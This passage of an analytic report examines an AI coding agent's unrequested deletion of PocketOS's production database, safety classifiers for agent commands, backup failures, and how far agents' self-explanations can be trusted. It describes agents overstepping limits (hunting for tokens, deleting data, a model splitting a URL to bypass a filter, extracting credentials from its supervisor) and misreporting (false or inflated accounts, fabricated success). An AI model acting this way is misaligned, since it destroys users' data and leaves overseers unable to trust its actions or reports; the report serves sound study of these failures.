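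Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

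The classifier blocked 800 commands that people had approved, and people blocked six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0%, with the classifier alone, to 89.6%. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both.

The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports using sandboxes, which reduce the number of prompts. But even 17% is low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

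The study may overstate how inattentive developers are at work. The testers used a prepared environment and had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic was also announcing that it would make auto mode the default, a decision the study supported. But a developer could be several times as careful as the testers and still do worse than the classifier.

The 89% may also overstate the classifier's chance of catching the PocketOS deletion. The study used clearly dangerous commands that somebody had inserted, while the PocketOS deletion came from the agent's own attempt to solve a problem. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real over-eager actions in Anthropic's March test, though the sample is small and the classifier has changed since.

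Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent had done something about as serious as deleting rows from a production database without an explicit request. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

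In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If Cursor's users behave similarly, loosened approval settings at PocketOS would have been ordinary.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They presumably reject many of those plans over design rather than danger, but a plan is still easier to judge than a line of code. A developer who would approve a curl command out of habit might well have objected to the sentence "I will delete the staging volume to fix the login".

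Claude Code's classifier would probably have blocked the PocketOS command. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasoning or the contents of files. Its input would have included a request about staging followed by a deletion the user hadn't mentioned. It couldn't have identified the volume as production, but an unrequested and irreversible deletion is grounds for blocking in any environment.

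Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is reasonable for planned changes, but the PocketOS task was in staging, so nobody following the advice would have known it applied.

### What Cursor changed after April

Cursor has since adopted a similar classifier. According to Cursor's *Run Modes* page as of late November 2026, a mode called Auto-review became the recommended default on 29 May, five weeks after the deletion. A week before that change, Cursor stopped offering Ask Every Time to new users, who can get the same effect by choosing Allowlist mode and leaving the list empty. The page doesn't connect either change to PocketOS.

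Under Auto-review, commands on the allowlist still run immediately. Other terminal commands run in the sandbox if they can, and a classifier reviews the rest. The PocketOS command needed to reach an address outside the default list, so it would have gone to the classifier unless somebody had allowed curl or opened up network access. Cursor's classifier can open files on the user's machine to help it judge a command, unlike the version of Anthropic's classifier described in March. If Cursor's classifier blocks something, the agent can try another approach or have Cursor ask the user.

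Cursor warns that the classifier makes mistakes but gives no error rate. The classifier runs on small models, currently Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Anthropic's Haiku as a fallback, so Anthropic's 89% figure may not apply. Customers can tell it in plain English which actions to question, and could easily add a sentence about Railway deletions. But that sentence would be another written instruction to a model, and Cursor promises only that the classifier will "lean toward" following it. The classifier's task doesn't include fixing the credential error, so it may be less likely than the agent to disregard the instruction.

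Run Everything is still available and still skips the classifier.

On 1 October, Cursor added a setting that makes an agent ask before reading files outside the project folder. This is the first of the listed changes to address the search for the token. It is off by default, and it would have helped PocketOS only if the token was stored outside the project folder. Crane has described the file containing the token as unrelated to the task, but hasn't said which folder it was in.

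## What happened to the backups and how the data was restored

The agent's command also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, so Crane had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. With a recent backup, PocketOS might have recovered on Friday afternoon, but Crane didn't learn until Sunday that Railway still had the recent data.

### Why one call removed the backups too

Railway customers can schedule volume backups or make them manually, and the dashboard lists them. Crane writes that Railway keeps these backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab explains the loss differently, writing that the API call "performed a cascading delete on the model", which made the backups "look unavailable in the UI". "Model" here means a type of record in Railway's database, not the AI model. Railway presumably has a record for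 each volume and linked records for its backups, and a cascading delete removes the linked records along with the main one.

In both accounts, a single call made the backups disappear from the dashboard. Crane believed the backup data was gone, but Abdelwahab's phrase "look unavailable" suggests that at least some of it still existed.

Railway's backup method gives Crane's version some support. Railway's documentation page *Backups* describes the backups as incremental and copy-on-write. Such a system copies almost nothing when it takes a backup. It marks the volume's current blocks as part of the backup, and when the database later changes a block, the system keeps both the old version and the new one. If 200 megabytes of a 10-gigabyte database have changed since last night, last night's backup needs only about 200 megabytes of its own and shares the other 9.8 gigabytes with the live database.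 Frequent backups therefore take up little extra space, but anything that destroys the shared blocks destroys the backup too.

Crane is therefore probably close to right about where the backups were, though Railway hasn't confirmed it. In *Backup security / reliability*, char-perc asked where Railway stores volume backups, and the accepted answer was that "internal infrastructure will not be discussed publicly".

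The line Crane quotes is about wiping a volume, which empties it but leaves it in place. He reasonably applied it to deletion too. He also calls the line "buried", and it is in a list of caveats at the bottom of the page. Some customers had found it before the incident. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny described often wiping test volumes and worried about doing the same to production, "only to discover backups are gone too". Another user had the same problem and knew of no protection.

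Customers couldn't download their backups directly and keep them somewhere safer. When Railway launched the feature, it told customers in *Volume Backups* to restore a backup first and then copy the files out with a separate tool. For a PostgreSQL database, the usual alternative is `pg_dump`, which exports the contents to a file.

A copy stored with the original still protects against some common mistakes, so Crane goes too far in arguing that it protects against "zero failure modes that actually matter". If a faulty update empties a table, for example, last night's snapshot still has the rows. But the snapshot doesn't help if someone deletes the volume or the disk underneath it fails, and many customers presumably thought they were covered for both.

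### The weekend without recent bookings

A three-month gap is especially bad for car rental firms. Most customers collecting a car on a given Saturday probably booked it within the previous three months, so the old backup would have held few of that day's bookings and many for rentals that had already finished.

Crane and the firms rebuilt the bookings from records that were poor substitutes for the database. A payment record from Stripe normally shows who paid and how much, but not necessarily which car they reserved. A confirmation email may have all the details, but someone has to find the email and retype them.

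Firms that had signed up with PocketOS in the previous 90 days had no account in the old backup, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane wrote on Saturday that he expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out, but Sunday's recovery should have restored most of the missing accounts.

### Which copy Railway restored

Cooper told ABC News that Railway has "both user backups as well as disaster backups". According to Abdelwahab, disaster backups are offsite copies for emergencies such as hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, and Railway makes them even for customers who haven't configured any backups.

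Neither man states which kind of backup Railway used for PocketOS. A disaster backup is more likely, because Abdelwahab mentions the offsite copies while explaining the recovery, and because a volume backup might not have survived the deletion. But if the call removed only the records of the volume backups, Railway could have restored those records and used PocketOS's own latest backup.

Cooper's figure of 30 minutes for the restoration fits either explanation. Railway customers can normally restore a volume backup in a few minutes at most, and copying a small company's database back from another site could easily take 30.

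How much of Crane's criticism holds depends on which kind of backup Railway used. If it used a disaster backup, he was right that the volume backups were useless in this case, and PocketOS got its data back from a copy Railway had made for its own emergencies. If it used a volume backup, the deletion had hidden that backup, not erased it.

### Why the answer took two days

While Crane waited to hear whether Railway could recover the data, he suspected either that it couldn't and was working out how to tell him, or that it had no way of recovering data at that level and was "scrambling to construct one". The first guess was wrong, but the second may have been partly right, because a company can have copies without having a procedure for restoring one customer's data from them.

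Railway hasn't explained the delay. If the restoration took half an hour, most of the two days was spent on something other than copying data. It was a weekend, and perhaps few employees knew about the disaster backups or could authorise their use. Or engineers may have been working on the problem since Friday, in which case the half-hour covers only the last step.

Railway's support usually tells customers who ask for a hidden copy that there isn't one. The customer who deleted a production volume on 13 April had asked and was offered nothing. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for any infrastructure-level snapshot of a PostgreSQL volume replaced by accident, and was told that backups are opt-in and that there was "no path forward" if the user had wiped the volume instead of deleting it. In September, pernorrgren, in *Volume data loss*, asked about copies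 that don't appear in the dashboard, and Railway's support bot answered that no automatic snapshots were available unless the customer had enabled them. The bot told oscarkabanda-cyber, in *vibrantlifecenter*, that Railway doesn't recover "data lost to user-initiated actions".

These answers seem to conflict with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway makes disaster backups for everyone. The bot may not have information about them, or Railway may have decided not to use them for customers' mistakes. Crane would probably have received a similar answer from ordinary support. But his case reached the chief executive, and the publicity probably helped, since his post had more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday.

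Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, cited PocketOS to ask for the same treatment. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway to check its disaster backups after a command destroyed the tables in a live business's database. The accepted answer was that these were "two very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume through Railway's API, which counted as an infrastructure event, whereas docrocket-mad's volume was intact. The data had been lost inside the database, and Railway couldn't roll back individual queries.

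That distinction doesn't quite address the request, because docrocket-mad was asking for a copy of the volume, not for Railway to reverse a query. An offsite copy from before the command would have contained the tables, however they were lost afterwards. Railway may have good reasons to refuse, since each rescue presumably takes an engineer's time. But docrocket-mad had a point in complaining that Railway's post on PocketOS "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does". An ordinary volume backup would have been enough in this case if it had been enabled.

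### Whether anything was lost for good

PocketOS probably lost very little data permanently. Abdelwahab writes that the company is "back up with all their data". Crane's announcement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), was "They have recovered the data (thank God!)" and didn't mention anything missing. He had described "significant data gaps" in his Saturday post, when PocketOS was still running on the old backup, but some reports present those gaps as lasting.

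"All" may not be strictly true, because a backup can't contain anything written after it was made. With a daily schedule, the newest volume backup could have been almost 24 hours old. Abdelwahab's post doesn't mention how often Railway makes disaster backups, and neither the post nor Cooper's statement gives the age of the copy Railway restored.

PocketOS would also have had to merge Railway's restored copy, which ended on Friday, with the three-month-old backup that the rental firms had been using since then. That backup now also held the rebuilt bookings and any new ones from the weekend. Many databases number their records in sequence, so a booking made that Saturday could have had the same number as one from February. Crane hasn't described how PocketOS combined the databases, or whether any bookings were lost.

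### What Railway changed, and what it tells customers now

Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well as volumes, so both can be recovered for a time after a call like the agent's. This fixes the immediate problem, but the backups still depend on the volume. Railway's documentation still includes the line that Crane quoted, and there seems to be no delay when a customer wipes a volume, judging by the reply to muckenhammer-create.

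Railway has become more open about what volume backups can't do. In its customer guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, it writes that they protect against "data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself" and recommends combining them with `pg_dump` exports and point-in-time recovery.

PostgreSQL records every change in a log, and Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a feature that continuously copies this log to a storage bucket separate from the volume. The bucket also receives a full copy of the database every week and a smaller one every day. To restore the database, Railway loads the latest copy from before the chosen moment and replays the log up to that point. Customers can go back about four weeks, but no earlier than when they switched the feature on. With this feature in place, PocketOS might have lost only the data from the last minute or so before the deletion.

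The table compares the three kinds of copy. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from where Railway keeps each one.

| What goes wrong | Volume backup | Point-in-time recovery | Export kept outside Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update empties some tables | Restores the last snapshot | Restores the moment before | Restores the last export |
| Someone deletes the volume | Lost once the delay ends | Probably survives | Survives |
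| Someone deletes the whole project | Lost once the delay ends | Probably lost | Survives |
| Railway itself is offline | Out of reach | Probably out of reach | Survives |

Railway is more pessimistic than this in its guide, where it tells customers that only offsite exports survive the deletion of a volume. That may be more cautious than necessary, since the log archive is not on the volume. But in Railway's own example of an "offsite" export, the customer creates a storage bucket in the same project as the database and sends the exports there, although Railway mentions storage outside its platform as an alternative. Deleting the project would presumably delete that bucket too, and the token that PocketOS's agent found could delete whole projects.

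On 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took the platform offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. The outage gave Railway's customers another reason to keep a copy of their data elsewhere. It also led The Pragmatic Engineer to reissue *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), about a $124 billion fund whose data Google Cloud had deleted. Google's copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss, and the fund recovered because it had a backup with another company.

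A backup stored outside Railway can still be vulnerable to an agent with a broad token. In Railway's example, the program that uploads the exports reads the storage password from its settings on Railway. Anyone with full access to the account can read those settings too. To be safe from an agent like PocketOS's, the outside storage would also have to block deletions made with that password.

Railway advises customers to practise restoring a backup and to record how long it took and how old the data was. Crane learned only after the deletion that the data in PocketOS's own backup was three months old.

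## What the agent's written explanation can and cannot show

The agent's reply to Crane is the only direct evidence that it expected the deletion to stay within staging. The reply is about 175 words long, and Crane published it without the exact wording of his question. It covers both what the agent did and why, and the reasons are much harder to check than the actions.

### Sorting the claims

The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation on volumes, that it hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume's ID, and that no one had asked it to delete anything. Anyone with PocketOS's session log could check these claims in a few minutes.

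| What the agent wrote | Kind of claim | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| It did not read Railway's documentation | Action | Session log |
| It did not check whether environments shared the volume's ID | Action | Session log |
| Nobody asked it to delete anything | Action | The user's messages in the log |
| It "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging | Belief | Any reasoning it wrote before the command |
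| It wanted to "fix" the credential mismatch | Motive | Any reasoning it wrote before the command |
| It should have asked first or found a safer solution | Judgement | Nothing in the log, but most engineers would agree |
| It "violated every principle" it was given | Judgement | The full text of its rules |

Even the claims about actions need some interpretation. A model may have learned how volumes work from Railway's documentation in training, even if it never opened a page during the task. If the agent got the volume's ID from a listing that also named the environment, it had the relevant information, whether or not it used it.

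The agent's judgements are exaggerated. It called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but the same token could have deleted whole projects, and Railway recovered the data two days later. It also said it had violated "every principle", but it listed only four failings, and only two of them, guessing and acting without a request, clearly match the two rules it had quoted. Its instructions presumably included many other rules that it followed.

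The reply, which Crane presents as verbatim, also doesn't mention that the agent searched for a token and used a credential meant for domains. Someone who read only the reply would conclude that the agent had been careless with a command, and would not learn that it had gone looking for a token to run it.

### How a model writes about its own past

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text from the conversation so far. If Crane asked the question in the same session, Cursor would normally have sent the model the earlier conversation, including the rules, the request, the commands and their results. The model would then have written a reply that fitted all of this. The only record of its reasons it could consult was any reasoning it had written down at the time.

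When the same model processes the same text again, it largely repeats its original internal calculations, which could include some of what led to the deletion. Researchers disagree about how well models can report these calculations.

If Crane asked in a new session, the model had much less information to base its explanation on. ServiceNow's Regan asked in May whether Crane had done so, but no written answer is available. The agent's mention of the credential mismatch suggests it could see the original session, unless Crane's question mentioned the mismatch.

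A question such as "why did you delete our database?" presupposes that the model did it and implies that the user is unhappy. Chatbots tend to accept such premises even when they are false. For the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a blogger opened new conversations and complained about things ChatGPT had never done. ChatGPT apologised for recommending a giraffe as a chief executive and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park. It also apologised for telling the blogger to plant radishes too late, and said it had relied on generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans.

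The radish example is the most useful because ChatGPT's explanation is so reasonable that a gardener who had received bad advice would probably have believed it. ChatGPT had no earlier conversation to consult, so the example is a reason to doubt the stated motives of PocketOS's agent. It is not a reason to doubt the deletion, because the agent did send that command.

OpenAI has tried to make admissions more reliable through training. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a "confession", a separate report that the model writes after its answer when a system message requests one. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. OpenAI found that a model that had misbehaved was very likely to admit it.

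In one example from OpenAI, a model was asked to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those numbers, but said in its confession that the first one didn't appear to have 12 words, which a reader can check by counting. PocketOS's agent also listed rules it had broken, but it was answering a user whose data it had just deleted, and its most important claim was about what it had believed, which nobody can check that way.

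### Crane's reading and the sceptics'

Crane treats the reply as testimony. He calls it "the agent on the record, in writing" and contrasts it with his own speculation about why agents fail. This view has some merit. If the agent could see the session, it had better information than almost anyone who has since commented on the case. Crane could read the log, and he published the reply without correcting it. The agent also raised a specific possibility, that staging and production shared a volume ID, which fits what is known of Railway's system.

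People trust a human confession partly because the person risks something by making it. An employee who admits to deleting a database might lose their job, so they have little reason to confess falsely. A model faces no comparable risk, and its training may have made apologising the easiest response. The remark about shared IDs could also be an inference made after the deletion, since a shared ID is one of the obvious explanations when a staging task destroys production data.

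The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised taking the details with "a grain of salt" because some came from the chatbot itself. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argued that a chatbot "can't actually confess to anything" and that nobody should expect it to assign blame accurately. Its writer added that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own.

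Gizmodo is right about fault, because the agent blamed only itself even though Railway's lack of a delay and PocketOS's stored token also contributed to the loss. Although a chatbot can't confess in the human sense, its factual statements still have some value because some of them can be compared with the log. The forcefulness of the reply is poor evidence either way, since it may reflect only the tone of the question and of PocketOS's rules.

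### Agents' reports compared with their logs

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions by real developers, mostly with Claude Code. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Given how much these reports left out, it isn't surprising that PocketOS's agent didn't mention the token, and the omission is weak evidence of concealment.

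The researchers also checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They had picked claims that received different verdicts from an automatic checker, so these figures don't give an overall error rate. In one unsupported case, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests.

In one study, agents' reports tended to match their actions when they had followed their plans. When they had departed from their plans, their reports described something closer to the plan than to what they had done, and larger departures tended to come with larger shifts towards the plan (a correlation of 0.55). The PocketOS agent may have done something similar when it described its action as "deleting a staging volume" after it had deleted a production one. It may have been recalling its plan rather than describing the result, though the study measured only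 the order and type of actions, not their targets.

Many errors in agents' reports make the agent look better. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), coding agents that can no longer recover from a mistake commonly fabricate a success instead of reporting failure. Anthropic gave its models transcripts of flawed coding work and asked for a summary, sometimes adding encouragement such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, though Anthropic had picked transcripts in which a model had already misled the user.

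PocketOS's agent made the opposite error and exaggerated its guilt. Both errors may come from writing what seems to fit the situation, such as good news at the end of a task or remorse after an accusation. Researchers could test this by asking an agent both an encouraging question and an accusing one about the same failed session.

Self-criticism can also sound perceptive without showing good judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then learned the right answer and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, referring to stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when the models worked blind. Each session was separate, so the model couldn't learn from its explanations.

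### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. A common test is to add a misleading hint to a question, find the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the hint appears in the reasoning.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this test to models whose weights are public and collected 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. The table shows where the models acknowledged the hint.

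| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in the reasoning in almost 88% of cases, but in the final answer in only about 33%. The study detected acknowledgement by keyword, so it could count cases where a model mentioned a hint without admitting that it had relied on it.

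The agent's reply to Crane was a final answer. If this result carries over, any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence than that reply. A line in that reasoning such as "this will only affect staging" would support the claim that the agent guessed. The comparison is loose because Crane asked directly for a reason, while the models in the study were answering ordinary questions.

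Faithfulness is hard to measure. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another rated 82.6%. The methods disagreed most, by 43 percentage points, about hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Models were also less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. An upset customer's question is a kind of social pressure, so it would be unsurprising if the question shaped the PocketOS reply without the agent mentioning it.

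### Whether models can observe their own states

Introspection is a model's ability to report on its internal states without inferring them from the text in front of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this ability at Anthropic by altering a model's internal states. He recorded the model's activity on a prompt containing a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on a comparison prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

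When Lindsey injected a concept at the best place and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named it about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given it away. Lindsey concludes that the models have some introspective ability but that "failures of introspection remain the norm". He also warns that the models may have made up other details in their replies, such as how a thought felt.

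Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Crane's question because it was about something the model had apparently already done. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's earlier answer as if the model had written it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that answer, the model called the word intentional. This suggests that models sometimes use their earlier internal states when explaining themselves. But the explanation can still be wrong, because the model hadn't chosen the word in either case.

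Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection in a strong sense. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no tampering. Four models with public weights often reported tampering, even when instructed to distinguish it from the effect of the prompt. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment on the Claude models he used, because only Anthropic has access to their internals.

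Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models had to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. One test measured how a model resolved a conflict between a fact from its training, such as the capital of France, and a false statement in the prompt. On one version, Llama 3 70B predicted the label correctly 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Simple classifiers given only two of the names involved scored 50% and 57%, so the models didn't need access to their internal activity to score as they did.

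*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to models' self-reports. In its experiments, changing a model's internal activity while keeping the visible text the same affected what the model reported. This is evidence that internal activity can causally affect reports, but the changes were artificial. It doesn't show that a model can accurately report the reasons behind a decision it made during a long coding session.

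Singh and colleagues' approach suggests a way to check the PocketOS reply. Someone could give the session log to a different model, tell it that the deletion had destroyed production data, and ask why the agent had done it. If that model also answered that the agent had guessed the deletion would stay within staging, an outside reader could infer everything in Opus 4.6's explanation. The explanation might still be right, but the fact that it came from the agent would be no extra reason to believe it.

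### Signs of transgression inside the model

Anthropic has looked for evidence of what its models represent internally when they misbehave. One tool separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features, each tending to be active when the model processes a recognisable idea. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that features associated with danger or rule-breaking were often active when early versions of the model overstepped.

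In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during this. Anthropic concluded that the model showed some awareness of crossing a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it knew its actions were wrong.

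Anthropic tested whether such features affect behaviour by artificially strengthening the one for unsafe code in this case. The model became less likely to search for credentials and more likely to refuse outright. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, apparently because the model no longer considered doing it. In some other cases, moderate strengthening made the bad behaviour more common. A danger feature can therefore be active whether the model acts or decides to stop.

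Anthropic found similar signs in Mythos 5. In one test, the system prompt forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked the model's first attempt to fetch a page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into pieces to get past the filter. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced the description "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter" for this step. Anthropic cautions that the tool's output can include invented details and shows only what the model associates with its situation.

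These findings allow for a less innocent explanation of the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent registered the danger, deleted the volume anyway, and later called it a guess. But they come from other models, and Anthropic mostly studied sessions it had selected because something had gone wrong. In at least one case, an early version of Mythos Preview ran an overly broad database search that exposed an answer it was not supposed to see, and no worrying features were active when it wrote the search. That suggests an accident, though the model then hid what it had seen.

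Even a strong danger signal in Opus 4.6 would not show what the model believed about the volume. It could recognise `volumeDelete` as destructive and still expect it to destroy only staging data. Anthropic used an earlier version of its translation tool on Opus 4.6, so if it had the session log, it could look for clues that the model associated the volume with production, though these would not be an exact record of the model's thoughts.

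### The Replit agent's false account

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software in a browser, deleted the software investor Jason Lemkin's live database despite instructions not to make changes without permission. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent, which later wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment".

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin described this in posts on X, which LatestLY reproduces and which are the closest thing to a primary account. He then added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

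Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which differs slightly from his post, but both accounts contradict the agent's answer. Lemkin thought the agent might have made up the answer or lacked information about the recovery options. He could have checked it against Replit's guide, which, as quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said the company had backups and restoring one took a single click, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

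Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025), published several days after Lemkin's posts, repeated the false claim that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost, even though it had already been corrected. The article also quotes the agent suggesting that "something happened" to clear the database, as if the cause were unknown. The agent thus gave evasive, remorseful and false accounts of the same incident.

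In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke points out that Lemkin had berated the agent and asked it to write an apology letter, and he argues against forcing a model to admit a mistake. The posts don't establish that Lemkin's tone caused the false claim, but the case is a good reason not to treat an agent's remorse as evidence that the rest of its account is true.

The Replit agent was wrong about the platform, not about its own motives, so its error doesn't show that PocketOS's agent misreported why it acted. The two cases are more alike in that both agents described a recoverable loss as irreversible. A user who believes such a claim may stop trying to recover the data.

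### What stands without the explanation

Railway confirmed the request, the token's access and the loss of a production volume, so the evidence for the deletion doesn't depend on the agent's reply to Crane. Crane's account of the search for the token doesn't depend on the reply either, because the reply doesn't mention a token.

Without the agent's written explanation, the deletion would still count as over-eager, since by Crane's account nobody had asked for it. We would have to infer from the order of events that the agent was trying to fix the credential mismatch, though that inference would be fairly safe.

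Without the agent's written explanation, there would be no direct evidence that it guessed about staging. A guess would still be plausible, because deleting production's volume would not normally fix a login in staging, so an agent trying to fix staging had little reason to do it knowingly. But the agent may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to, in which case "I guessed" would be a description it came up with afterward. It may also have noticed the risk and carried on.

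Better information or a more specific rule might have stopped the agent if it was mistaken about the risk or hadn't considered it, but wouldn't reliably have stopped it if it recognised the risk and went ahead.
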